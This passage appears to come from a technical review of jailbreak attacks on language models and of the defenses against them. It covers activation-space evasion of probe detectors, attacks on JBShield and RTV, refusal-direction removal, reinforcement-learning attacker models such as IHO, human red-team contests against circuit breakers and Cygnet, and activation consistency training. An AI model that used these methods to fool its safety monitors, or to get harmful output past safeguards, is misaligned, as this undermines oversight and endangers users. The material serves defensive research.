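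Zhang and colleagues calculate this joint share by multiplying the ASR by the share of prompts that escape detection, which assumes the two are unrelated. If half of an attack's prompts worked and the other half escaped detection, the formula would give 25%, but the true share would be zero. The assumption hardly matters when a detector catches almost nothing, but it could matter a great deal when a detector catches most prompts.

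### Retraining on the new examples

A defender can collect the obfuscated activations and train a new probe on them. Bailey and colleagues repeated this in rounds. In each round, the attacker optimized new input vectors against the current probe, and the defender then trained a probe on the attacks from every round so far. They did this with an MLP probe and with an ensemble of linear probes.

Each new probe caught every earlier attack, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find one that the latest probe missed. The model kept giving harmful replies, at a high rate against the MLP probe and at a noisier rate, averaging about 50%, against the group of linear probes. On a two-dimensional plot, the attacks moved around within the cluster of harmless activations. Bailey and colleagues can't rule out that the attacker would eventually run out of new places in that cluster, but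 they saw no clear sign of it. The probes read only the end of the prompt.

They had more success changing the model. They kept the probe fixed and trained Llama-3-8B so that the probe would classify obfuscated inputs correctly. Before this training, an attack needed 256 steps (about ten minutes on one GPU) to reach an ASR of 95% with the probe's recall at zero. Afterward, 64 times as many steps (16,384, or about ten hours) gave an ASR of only 35%, but the probe's recall was still zero.

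### A task on which evasion had a price

Complying with a harmful request is fairly easy for a model, and a judge model that reads the reply can't check whether the instructions would work. Bailey and colleagues therefore chose a task with a checkable answer, writing SQL, the language for querying databases. They built SQL detectors on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, some using sparse autoencoder features and others reading the activations directly. They then tried to make the model write SQL without setting off the detectors.

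The detectors' recall fell to nearly zero, though one of them, which used 30 hand-picked features per layer, was unreliable even before any attack, with recall of 0% at a 1% false alarm rate and 100% at 2%. Almost all the replies still contained SQL, but the code returned the right answer on a test database less often than it did without evasion. The code got worse as the attacker had to hide from more of the model's 26 layers. This effect appeared with all four detectors and was slightly stronger for those built on sparse autoencoder features.

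This is the study's most encouraging result for defenders. It suggests that a model can write text that looks like SQL from many internal states but can write good SQL only from particular ones. If the same holds for harmful tasks that require skill, an attacker who evades a detector across many layers may get a less competent assistant. The evidence comes from one task on one small model, and a better search might find states that evade the detector and preserve the skill.

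Bailey and colleagues also found a limit to how far they could change a model's activations on ordinary conversations. They tried to keep the model's behavior the same while turning its activations as far as possible from their usual direction. By the time the cosine similarity between the new and original activations had fallen to about 0.3, the level for two unrelated conversations, the model's output was mostly incoherent.

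### Rerouted models and the implicit detector

Bailey and colleagues ran the same attacks on the rerouted Llama-3-8B and on the LAT version. When they did not try to fool a detector, a single set of optimized vectors drew harmful replies from the rerouted model on 95% of test requests. They credit this to optimizing toward a long harmful reply instead of a short affirmative opening. Schwinn and Geisler had reached 51.7% with separate vectors for each request and one reply per request, so the choice of target seems to matter as much for vectors as for written prompts.

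They then trained detectors on the rerouted model's activations and found that this attack got past many of them, even though it was not designed to evade detectors. Their explanation is that rerouting builds a kind of detector into the model's weights, which scrambles activations that look harmful. A successful attack has to avoid triggering this mechanism, and activations that avoid triggering it also look harmless to detectors outside the model. The LAT model behaved similarly.

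An outlier test on the prompt's activations worked better on the rerouted model than on the original, probably because rerouting makes harmful activations more unusual. Probes on the reply's activations also continued to work, though their scores moved toward the harmless range. When the attacker also targeted these detectors, all of them failed, and the model still gave harmful replies to more than 75% of requests.

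Zou and colleagues' attack-agnostic claim rests on the premise that harmful output needs one recognizable internal state. The retraining experiment is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that premise. A weaker form still holds, since attackers who don't try to hide usually do leave a recognizable state. Hiding it takes extra computation and, at least for SQL, makes the model somewhat less competent. A detector can therefore be worth running against ordinary misuse even if it doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of it.

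### JBShield's 0% and the re-test

JBShield's developers tested it against informed attackers themselves. They changed the objectives of three attacks to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and made 50 prompts per attack for each of five models. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR was 0% for all three. Other models did worse, with 14% for the GCG-based attack on Mistral-7B and 18% for the AutoDAN-based one on Vicuna-7B. (The text of *JBShield* puts the average for the AutoDAN-based attack at 0.4%, but the figures in its own table average 3.6%.)

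*Revisiting JBShield* returned to Llama-3-8B with a new attack. It reports that the original paper doesn't describe the objectives of its informed attacks in detail and that no public code could be found, so nobody can say why those attacks failed. The new attack searches for a suffix to prevent refusal and lower the toxic score, and the paper also tested each aim alone. An attack succeeded if the reply was harmful and the detector didn't flag it.

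| Aim of the search | Requests with a finished suffix (of 100) | ASR among those (%) | Successes among all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent refusal | 98 | 6.1 | 6 |
| Lower the toxic score | 94 | 50.0 | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4 | 47 |
| Both, against detection and mitigation | 88 | 30.7 | 27 |

The attack works because JBShield raises the alarm only when the toxic score and the jailbreak score are both above their thresholds. Every suffix from the combined search left the jailbreak score above its threshold, but none of those in the third row of the table did so for the toxic score. The last row adds JBShield's second stage, which adjusts the activations of suspicious prompts to restore refusal. This stage can respond to a high jailbreak score alone, which probably explains why it stopped some attacks that the alarm had missed.

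Across five versions of the test, the average ASR against detection was 46.2%, counting only requests for which the search produced a finished suffix. Counting all requests, the average falls to about 43% and the best result falls from 53.4% to 47%. The paper concludes that a good attack needs both aims, but when all requests are counted, lowering the toxic score alone did just as well.

*Revisiting JBShield* tested whether different calibration examples would help by recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind and attacking each version afresh. The attack success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% against detection alone and from 26.4% to 38.0% with mitigation added, and it did not fall steadily as the number of examples increased.

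### Watching several layers at once

The same researchers propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives a profile of 15 numbers. It flags the prompt if this profile is far, by Mahalanobis distance, from those of both known harmless and known harmful prompts. It doesn't flag plain harmful prompts, because the model should refuse those by itself. At a 5% false positive rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts that the attack on JBShield had produced, and at 1% it caught 81% of them.

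Two attacks designed with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 4 and 7 of 100 requests, whereas an attacker who did not have to evade RTV could jailbreak the model on 95% of requests. The better of the two attacks took 515 search steps on average, against 40 for the attack on JBShield. *Revisiting JBShield* explains the difficulty by a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The attacker has to push the activations away from the refusal direction to stop the refusal, but also has to match the usual profile of harmless prompts at every monitored layer and token to look harmless.

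It is unclear how much suppressing refusal conflicts with evading RTV. The model doesn't refuse harmless prompts, so suppressing refusal should make a prompt's profile more like theirs. The paper's own measurements suggest this too, since harmless prompts score above zero, harmful ones below, and prompts from the attack on JBShield near zero. Every prompt that escaped RTV also suppressed refusal, as one would expect if the two aims mostly agree. The difficulty may be in fully matching the harmless profile at three layers at once. The attack on JBShield brought its prompts close to zero at layer 18, but by layer 32 the model's own processing had moved them back toward the harmful profile. This would fit the SQL experiment, where hiding from more layers involved a larger tradeoff.

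The attack's objective also has a term that is meant to make prompts look harmless, but the squared distance from the harmless prompts is in its denominator. The search minimizes the objective, so the formula as printed favors prompts farther from the harmless profile. The smallest of five weights tried for this term worked best, as would happen if the term were weakening the attack. The formula could be a misprint, and the paper promises its code only after peer review. Until someone checks the code, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV resists informed attackers.

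RTV's developers acknowledge other weak spots. It caught only 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, so an attacker free to choose a method would start with these. PAIR prompts are worded naturally, which makes their activations close to those of harmless prompts. All the tests used Llama-3-8B, and none used optimized input vectors, which Bailey and colleagues used to beat Mahalanobis tests on raw activations. No outside group is known to have tested RTV.

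Other detectors from 2026 also look beyond a single layer. Zhang and colleagues propose one that records, layer by layer, which harmless examples a prompt's activations are closest to, and flags unusual sequences. They report that on Vicuna-7B it caught 85% of jailbreak prompts from an attacker who knew the method. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks such as GCG can suppress the final sign of refusal without removing the earlier activation pattern that leads to it, and they built a detector for that pattern. They tested it against informed attacks and disguised inputs, and report its limits as well as its promise. Such a detector would help against attackers who suppress only the final sign, but an attacker who knows about the earlier pattern can target that too.

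### Removing refusal as evasion of a classifier

The same geometry helps to explain an older attack, Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction $\hat r$ from each activation $x$. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, point out that $\hat r$ also defines a linear probe, $\phi(x)=\hat r\cdot x$, which predicts refusal when the score is positive. After the removal, the score is

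$$\phi(x') = \hat r\cdot x - (\hat r\cdot\hat r)(\hat r\cdot x) = 0$$

because $\hat r$ has length one. With $\hat r=(1,0)$, for instance, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The activation lands exactly on the probe's boundary, where the probe is completely undecided. Removal is therefore the smallest change that stops the probe from predicting refusal, and so the weakest attack that could count as evading it.

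A stronger attack would push activations past the boundary into the region where the model complies. Piras and colleagues fit a separate probe at each layer, since the best boundary may not pass through zero, and tune how far beyond it to push. One version adjusts each token's activation separately, while the other calculates a single shift for each prompt and adds it to every token's activation.

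| Model | ASR, refusal direction removed (%) | ASR, pushed past the boundary (%, two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 87.4 and 95.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3 | 89.9 and 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.6 | 86.8 and 95.6 |
| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 8.8 | 80.5 and 83.0 |

Zou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.2% when they attacked the rerouted Mistral through its activations, close to the 8.8% for plain removal. The model seemed resistant because the attack stopped too early. A better search showed that the model still had the harmful ability, as with the embedding attack.

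Part of the overall gain comes from tuning. Piras and colleagues tuned their attack on example requests, but first ran the older methods with default settings. They then gave the older methods the same tuning on four models where those methods had done well. The strongest older method averaged an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.7%, against 91.2% for the new attack, a much smaller gap than in the table.

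The attacker must be able to read and change the activations while the model runs, so the attack threatens open models and not hosted ones. Applying the shift constantly can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The attack relies on a linear boundary between requests that the model refuses and those it answers, which the researchers found in all 15 models they tested. They suggest that training could make this boundary harder to find by spreading refusal over a more complicated shape, much like defenses that spread refusal over several directions.

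## Trained attacker models and human testers

People who use a hosted chatbot can only send messages and read the replies, but they can use each reply to decide what to try next. PAIR does this with a model that rewrites prompts, but the model handles each new request without learning from earlier ones. Researchers have since trained attacker models that learn from each success, and have also recruited people to write attacks by hand.

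### Reinforcement learning against circuit breakers

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker on the twelve defenses they tested: gradient search, a genetic search in which a language model proposes the mutations, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and human contestants. For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Ten of the defenses protect against prompt injection, where text that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions. The other two, circuit breakers and RPO (which adds an optimized safety prompt), protect against jailbreaks. The researchers used the trained language model to attack both.

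The attacker was a language model without safety training, so it didn't refuse to write attacks. Each session had five rounds. In each round the attacker proposed a prompt, received the defended model's reply and a score, and reflected on both before the next attempt. The session's score was the best of the five. The researchers ran 32 sessions per request and updated the attacker's weights with GRPO, an algorithm that makes the choices in better-scoring sessions more likely. Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE attack learns from scored replies in a similar way, but it changes a single prompt without updating any model's weights.

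The score against circuit breakers combined the HarmBench classifier's rating of the reply with a measure of how much probability the defended model assigned to a chosen harmful text. The second part requires the model's output probabilities, which few hosted services reveal in full. The attacker also received the methodology section of the circuit-breaker paper, which made it defense-aware. It had more access than an ordinary user but did not have the weights.

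Against circuit breakers, a trained attacker model had a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench. The same method reached 98% against RPO, where a gradient search reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand because trained attackers also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In a test of StruQ, a prompt-injection defense, one attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which raised the score without showing whether the defense worked.

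The 100% result is strong evidence against the claim that rerouting withstands every attack, but it is less informative about how hard rerouting is to break. The main text's two sentences on the result don't specify whether the target was the rerouted Mistral or the sturdier rerouted Llama-3. Nasr and colleagues also put no real limit on compute, because they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, and they don't count one as secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day.

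They discuss circuit breakers under the heading of training against existing attacks, and write that the method generates adversarial examples and trains on them. But Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as an alternative to adversarial training, and their training set contains harmful requests and replies, not attacks.

The difference doesn't affect the 100%, but it does affect the lesson Nasr and colleagues draw. They conclude that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, and that only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness. Zou and colleagues trained on a fixed set of harmful texts rather than attacks, so they had no attacks to overfit. LAT and CAT, which Nasr and colleagues didn't test, do search for new attacks during training, but those attacks are vectors rather than words.

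### Learning from ranked attempts

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They wanted a standard attack that any researcher could run on any defense, like those image researchers have had for years. Nasr and colleagues' attacker isn't suitable because it relies on a private model and a great deal of compute. The new attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), needs only the target's replies and a judge to score them.

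The attacking model is a masked diffusion language model. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but this kind starts with a row of blanks and fills them in step by step, taking account of the words on both sides. Given a harmful request, it fills in a short prompt. Its training aims to make the average harmfulness of the replies, $J$, as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{p} A_\theta(p\mid b_i)\;\bar h_i(p)$$

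Here $b_1$ to $b_N$ are the harmful requests, $A_\theta(p\mid b_i)$ is the probability that the attacker writes prompt $p$ for request $b_i$, and $\bar h_i(p)$ is the judge's average score, between 0 and 1, for the target's replies to that prompt.

The attacker can't follow a gradient through a target that returns only text, so IHO learns from comparisons. The attacker writes many prompts for each request, the target answers them, and the judge scores the answers. Limbach and colleagues then pair prompts that drew high scores, $p^+$, with prompts that drew low ones, $p^-$, and adjust the attacker with a method called direct preference optimization. Let $\rho(p)$ be the probability that the trained attacker writes prompt $p$, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the original writes it. The loss for one pair is then

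$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\rho(p^-)}{\rho(p^+)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. With $\beta=1$, the loss starts at $\ln 2\approx0.69$, since the two copies are still identical and both values of $\rho$ are 1. Once the trained attacker is twice as likely as the original to write the good prompt and half as likely to write the bad one, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss is about 0.22. The researchers then collect new attempts from the improved attacker and repeat the process.

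The method needs a judge that gives partial credit, because early attempts against a strong defense almost never succeed outright. Limbach and colleagues chose StrongREJECT, which checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the reply is. They chose it partly because Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harmfulness scores to the toxic gibberish that a model with circuit breakers produces when the defense works. An attacker trained on those scores would have learned to trigger the circuit breaker.

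### The benefit of a defense under better attacks

The researchers used the 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They trained one attacker per target on 60 of them and held back the other 40. Both groups included every category of harm. Each attack in the table below had 512 attempts per request, and a request counts as a success if at least one reply scored above 0.8. The table's figures are for the 60 training requests.

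| Attack | Llama-3-8B (ASR, %) | Rerouted (ASR, %) | LAT (ASR, %) | CAT (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| PAIR | 33 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Best-of-N | 73 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 72 | 13 | 22 | 42 |
| Inpainting | 58 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| IHO | 73 | 62 | 55 | 57 |

Best-of-N repeatedly tries the request with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker that other researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning. Inpainting uses the same diffusion model as IHO, but without IHO's training.

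Rerouting lowers the attack success rate of GCG from 53% to 0%. It prevents about 93% of the successes of Best-of-N, 82% of those of Jailbreak-R1, 45% for Inpainting and 15% for IHO. The rerouted model is the same in every test, so its apparent robustness depends largely on the attack used.

The 15% is too imprecise to show that a real benefit remains. Of 60 requests, 44 succeeded on the undefended model and 37 on the rerouted one, and a gap of seven could be chance. The three defended models differ from one another by even less, so the table isn't enough to rank them. For CAT, the undefended Llama-3 may also be the wrong comparison. Limbach and colleagues describe all three defenses as versions of Llama-3, but their list of downloaded models gives a CAT version of Llama 2 7B, and they may have tested that one.

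The limit of 512 attempts also excludes those used to train IHO. Based on the researchers' listed settings, training took roughly 90,000 attempts per target, or about 1,500 per training request. Best-of-N had only its 512, so part of IHO's lead over such attacks comes from extra queries, which a hosted service might notice. The comparison is fairer on held-out requests, which the attacker had never seen.

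| Model | IHO, training requests (ASR, %) | IHO, held-out requests (ASR, %) | Best other attack, held-out (ASR, %) | IHO, held-out, HarmBench's judge (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73 | 80 | 72 | 88 |
| Rerouted | 62 | 72 | 25 | 60 |
| Rerouted, with detector | 35 | 57 | 20 | 35 |
| LAT | 55 | 45 | 38 | 53 |
| CAT | 57 | 53 | 45 | 53 |

The attacker did as well on held-out requests as on its training requests against the rerouted model, so it had learned something general about getting past the defense. Limbach and colleagues think the held-out requests are slightly easier, since other attacks also tended to score higher on them. The attack carried over less well against LAT, succeeding on 18 of 40 held-out requests, compared with 32 against the undefended model. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15 against LAT. LAT therefore kept more of its benefit on held-out requests than rerouting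 did, at least according to this judge.

The detector in the third row is PolyGuard, a separate model that reads the prompt and the reply as text and replaces harmful replies with a fixed refusal. Limbach and colleagues used the same method to train the attacker against the combined system, because the attacker doesn't need to know which component blocked it. On the training requests, the detector lowered IHO's success rate from 62% to 35%, a larger reduction than rerouting itself gave, and no other attack exceeded 13%.

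### How harmful the replies were

IHO was trained on StrongREJECT's scores, so it may have learned to exploit that judge's errors. The last column of the table above gives results from HarmBench's classifier, which was not used in the training. Under this classifier, rerouting lowers IHO's success rate on the held-out requests from 88% to 60%, a much larger drop than the one from 80% to 72% under StrongREJECT. IHO's lead over Inpainting on the rerouted model is also smaller, at 10 points instead of 47. IHO is still the stronger attack, but some of its apparent power against rerouting depends on which judge is used.

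One of the researchers also labeled replies by hand, without knowing which attack or target had produced them. They labeled only replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, from attacks on a Qwen model, the rerouted Llama-3 and a commercial model. The correction lowered the success rates most on the rerouted model. For Inpainting, the judge had passed 65 replies from the rerouted model, covering 22 of the 60 requests. The labeler found genuinely harmful replies for only 7. The ASR fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, so the judge had overstated it threefold. (The 32% for Inpainting in the earlier table presumably comes from a different run.)

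IHO stayed clearly ahead of Inpainting after the correction. It had too many positive replies for one person to read, so the researchers labeled a sample, estimated the share $\hat p$ of positives that were really harmful, and calculated

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\Big]$$

where $B$ is the number of requests and $K_z$ the number of positive replies for request $z$. The formula treats every positive reply as an independent chance of real harm. If 30% of positives are genuine, a request with one positive counts as 0.3 of a success, but a request with 20 positives counts as 0.999. That is reasonable when the judge's mistakes are scattered at random. An attacker trained on the judge's scores may instead find, for a particular request, one kind of harmless reply that fools the judge every time. The formula would then count 20 copies of the same mistake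 as a near-certain success. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and that precision may vary between requests. The corrected figures for IHO are therefore probably still somewhat too high for requests where this happened, although the researchers also point out a smaller bias in the other direction.

There is some evidence that attackers drift toward milder harm on the rerouted model. When Limbach and colleagues trained PAIR's attacking model with the same procedure, its success rate rose on all the tested models except the rerouted one, where it fell. The average harmfulness score on that model still rose from 0.07 to 0.31 on the training requests. The researchers suspect that the attacker had learned to ask less harmful questions, which the model would answer more often. One of their published replies by the rerouted model with the detector shows the same drift.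 The original request was for a poem glorifying the Nazis, but the model wrote one praising an unnamed "party". StrongREJECT scored it 0.40, well below the threshold.

### An attack on a commercial model

Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose provider filters requests with an undisclosed classifier. Nothing indicates that this model uses rerouting or LAT, but the test shows what IHO can do with an ordinary user's access. With 128 attempts per request, the attacker trained on GLM succeeded on 85.0% of requests, compared with 27.5% for Inpainting and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. An attacker trained on an open Qwen model and then used against GLM did slightly better, at 92.5%. The researchers think training on Qwen worked better because Qwen complied more often in the early rounds.

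An attacker doesn't always have to practice on the real target. Attacks transferred well between models of similar robustness but poorly from weak models to strong ones. Someone attacking a hosted model with circuit breakers would therefore learn little from an ordinary open model, but might learn much from the version of Llama-3 trained with circuit breakers, which anyone can download.

The researchers had also planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during the first experiments, even though they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. A provider that watches for suspicious traffic can thus stop an attack that would have worked on its model. Tests on downloaded models don't include this protection, which should matter most against attackers who need thousands of attempts.

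### How 100% and 62% fit together

Nasr and colleagues report a 100% ASR against circuit breakers, and Limbach and colleagues 62%. The tests differ in several ways at once.

| | Nasr and colleagues | IHO | IHO, lower threshold | IHO, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | HarmBench | 60 from JailbreakBench, used in training | The same 60 | 40 from JailbreakBench, held out |
| Information for the attacker | Replies, output probabilities, description of the defense | Replies and judge scores | Replies and judge scores | Replies and judge scores |
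| Attempts per request | 32 sessions of five rounds, with training | 512 after training | 512 after training | 512 after training |
| Judge | HarmBench's classifier, with a check by hand | StrongREJECT above 0.8 | StrongREJECT above 0.5 | HarmBench's classifier above 0.8 |
| ASR on the rerouted model (%) | 100 | 62 | 100 | 60 |

Lowering the score a reply needs to count as a success from 0.8 to 0.5 can raise IHO's success rate from 62% to 100%. At 0.5, IHO succeeds on every training and held-out request against the rerouted, LAT and CAT models. Limbach and colleagues prefer 0.8 because judges give fewer false positives at that threshold, which matters a great deal when each request has 512 chances to produce one.

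Different thresholds for success explain little of the gap between the two groups' results, because HarmBench's classifier gives something close to a yes or no. It rated IHO's attacks as successful on only 60% of held-out requests. The rest of the gap must come from the attackers and the requests. Nasr and colleagues' attacker had read how the defense works and could see output probabilities, which show progress before any reply turns harmful. It was also scored on the same requests it worked on, whereas IHO was scored on requests it had never seen. Neither group ran its attacker on the other's benchmark, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

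The 100% figure better indicates whether a determined attacker who knows the defense can get a harmful reply. The 62% figure is closer to how often an attacker with fewer resources and less information gets a reply that a strict judge rates as seriously harmful. It could be too high, because another attack's success rate on the same model was two thirds lower when humans labeled the replies. It could also be too low, because a better attacker would presumably get more harmful replies.

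### People and longer conversations

People can switch to strategies that an automated search cannot propose. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants attacked prompt-injection defenses. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that the automated search had also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them worked on the problems and the search had one run. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

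The contest also shows that a low success rate per attempt can make a vulnerable system look safe. On some challenges, the share of submissions that worked rounds to 0.0%, yet competitors beat every challenge.

The contest didn't include circuit breakers. An earlier paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), tested both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training directly with human attackers. The testers held multi-turn conversations with defended models, including rerouted, LAT and Cygnet models, and reached success rates above 70% on HarmBench. The defenses' developers had reported single-digit rates for automated single-turn attacks.

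Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so the human result doesn't contradict what they measured. But that claim was narrow, because most people use chatbots in conversations with several turns. The defense is probably weaker there because an attacker can divide a harmful request into steps that each look mild, while the rerouting data consisted of short requests and replies. The human test replaced programs with people as well as one message with several, so it can't separate the two effects. Cascade, an automated multi-turn attack that Che and colleagues ran on rerouted and LAT models, also succeeded, which suggests that the extra turns matter even without a person to plan them.

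Expert testers break both defended and undefended models. In an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. He also said that robustness had improved, more because of developers' effort and investment than any growth in the models' intelligence. On that view, a defense can be worth having if it makes attacks take more work, even though a skilled team will eventually succeed.

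### Cygnet in public

Zou and several co-authors developed circuit breakers at the company Gray Swan. On its undated product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, Gray Swan offers Cygnet free in a chat window and through a paid API. The company invites everyone to stress-test it and concedes that no existing model can guarantee absolute safety. Zou and colleagues had reported no successful attacks on Cygnet in nine of their ten test conditions.

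Outsiders reportedly jailbroke Cygnet soon after it opened to the public. A single jailbreak is enough to show that zero successes in a laboratory test didn't mean zero in use, but estimating a success rate requires knowing the requests tried, the number of attempts and the version attacked. The version matters because Gray Swan says it keeps hardening Cygnet as it discovers new attacks, so a success rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. The 2024 human test gives firmer evidence.

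Gray Swan also entered three Cygnet models in a public contest with $40,000 in bounties, according to *Gray Swan AI*, an account apparently written by a participant. The organizers hid the names of all 25 models, so contestants didn't know which ones were Cygnet. Hiding the names makes the comparison between models fairer, but a defense-aware attacker would first want to know which model they were attacking. Contestants tried to get the models to produce instructions for making drugs, explosives and biological hazards, along with politically charged articles.

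Cygnet is also the clearest case of a developer saying that a model offered to the public uses these methods. Gray Swan mentions only "a set of state-of-the-art techniques" on its product page, but Zou and colleagues write that Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling a model's representations. Cygnet is a small commercial model built on Llama-3-8B, so this does not show whether the large chat assistants that most people use also have circuit breakers. The rerouted Llama-3 and LAT models that Limbach and colleagues attacked are research versions that anyone can download.

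## Newer defenses tested by their own authors

Most defenses from 2025 and 2026 start from a particular failure of the earlier ones. Removing the refusal direction still worked against latent adversarial training (LAT), and rerouted models lapsed into nonsense where a refusal would have been more useful. Some developers now also train an attacker against the finished model, as Nasr and colleagues did with defenses that other people had built. But a developer who does this still picks the attacker and decides when to stop, so a low success rate is only as informative as the test behind it. Five questions help in judging such a test:

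- Did the attacker search on the defended model, or reuse prompts prepared on another one?
- Did the attacker know how the defense works?
- Were the test requests new to both the defense and the attacker?
- How many attempts did the attacker get, in training and then on each request?
- What did the defense cost in usefulness?

Apart from one re-test of DeepRefusal by the developers of a rival method, the results below come from the people who built each defense.

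### Matching a disguised request to the plain one

A model that refuses a plain harmful request may comply when the same request is wrapped in a story or a professional pretext. Consistency training teaches the model to treat the two requests alike. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two versions of this method on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The output-level version trains the model to give the disguised request the same reply, including the reasoning, that the original model gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains on the model's internal states instead of its replies.

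Chat software puts the same markers around every message, so a plain request and its disguised version end in the same few tokens, usually about six. These close the user's turn, open the model's turn and, in a reasoning model, start its thinking. ACT compares activations at those positions only. With $h_{\text{orig}}$ for the frozen original model and $h_\theta$ for the model in training, the loss for one pair of prompts is

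$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{disguised}})[\ell,t] - h_{\text{orig}}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ runs over all layers and $t$ over the shared tokens. Suppose the plain request produces the activation $(2, 1)$ and the disguised one $(0, 3)$. The loss is $4+4=8$, and it reaches zero only when the disguised request also produces $(2, 1)$. Rerouting's loss is much looser, because it accepts any vector at right angles to the original. ACT also needs no harmful text and no written refusals, but it does need a model that already refuses the plain request. If the original complies, ACT will teach the new model to comply too.

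Each model's training set had 100 pairs, with disguises that had worked on the undefended model. Shah and colleagues took these disguises from PAIR or generated them with a small Qwen model. A second loss term penalized changes to the model's activations on 100 harmless instructions. The output-level version was trained on the same pairs.

### An attacker trained from scratch

To test the result, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for every combination of model and defense. In each session, the attacker had five rounds to write a prompt, read the target's reply and its StrongREJECT score, and try again. Its reward was the best score of the five. It trained on 15 harmful requests from HarmBench, which took about 1,800 attempts. Shah and colleagues then tested it on 85 new requests, with 40 attempts at each, and counted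 a request as broken if any reply scored at least 0.5.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 85 new requests, except in the first column of figures, which covers all 100.

| Model | ASR, no added defense (%) | ASR, ACT (%) | ASR, output-level (%) | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, ACT (%) | MMLU, output-level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
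| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 31 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 6 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 31 | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 30 | 58 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

This is a better test than the ones that accompanied circuit breakers and LAT. The attacker learned on the defended model and was tested on requests it had not seen. It was also competent, since it broke undefended models almost every time.

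The attacker was less well prepared in other ways. It was told only that the target had safety training, not how ACT works, and it never saw weights or probabilities. It had 1,800 practice attempts, a small fraction of what Limbach and colleagues gave IHO. It may also have started with the kinds of jailbreak that ACT was best trained to resist. Its opening examples were in the style of PAIR, the source of much of ACT's training data, and it was a Qwen model of the kind that had written some of the rest. An attacker that starts with jailbreaks the defense has trained against, and gets near-zero scores for them, has little to learn from. A longer run or different starting examples would show how much this matters.

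On GPT-OSS, ACT lowered the MMLU score by 7.9 points, more than the paper's description of "a few points" suggests. The output-level method lowered it by 2.4. Shah and colleagues don't report how often these models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, the kind of request on which rerouting did worst.

### Whether the training has to reach the internal states

On GPT-OSS, the attacker succeeded on about 1% of requests (one in 85) against both methods, but the output-level method preserved more of the model's ability. Jailbreak prompts prepared in advance never succeeded against the output-level method, while 4.5% succeeded against ACT. These results give no reason to train this model's internal states to defend against this attacker.

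The results were different on the other four models. ACT was well ahead on both Qwen models and on Gemma. On Phi-4 the gap on new requests was small, 0% against 6%, but on the 15 requests the attacker had practiced on, the output-level method failed 10 times and ACT never failed. Both methods learned from identical pairs, so the difference seems to come from where the training acts, though part of it may come from tuning. Shah and colleagues adjusted the size of ACT's weight changes for each model but used a single recipe for the output-level method.

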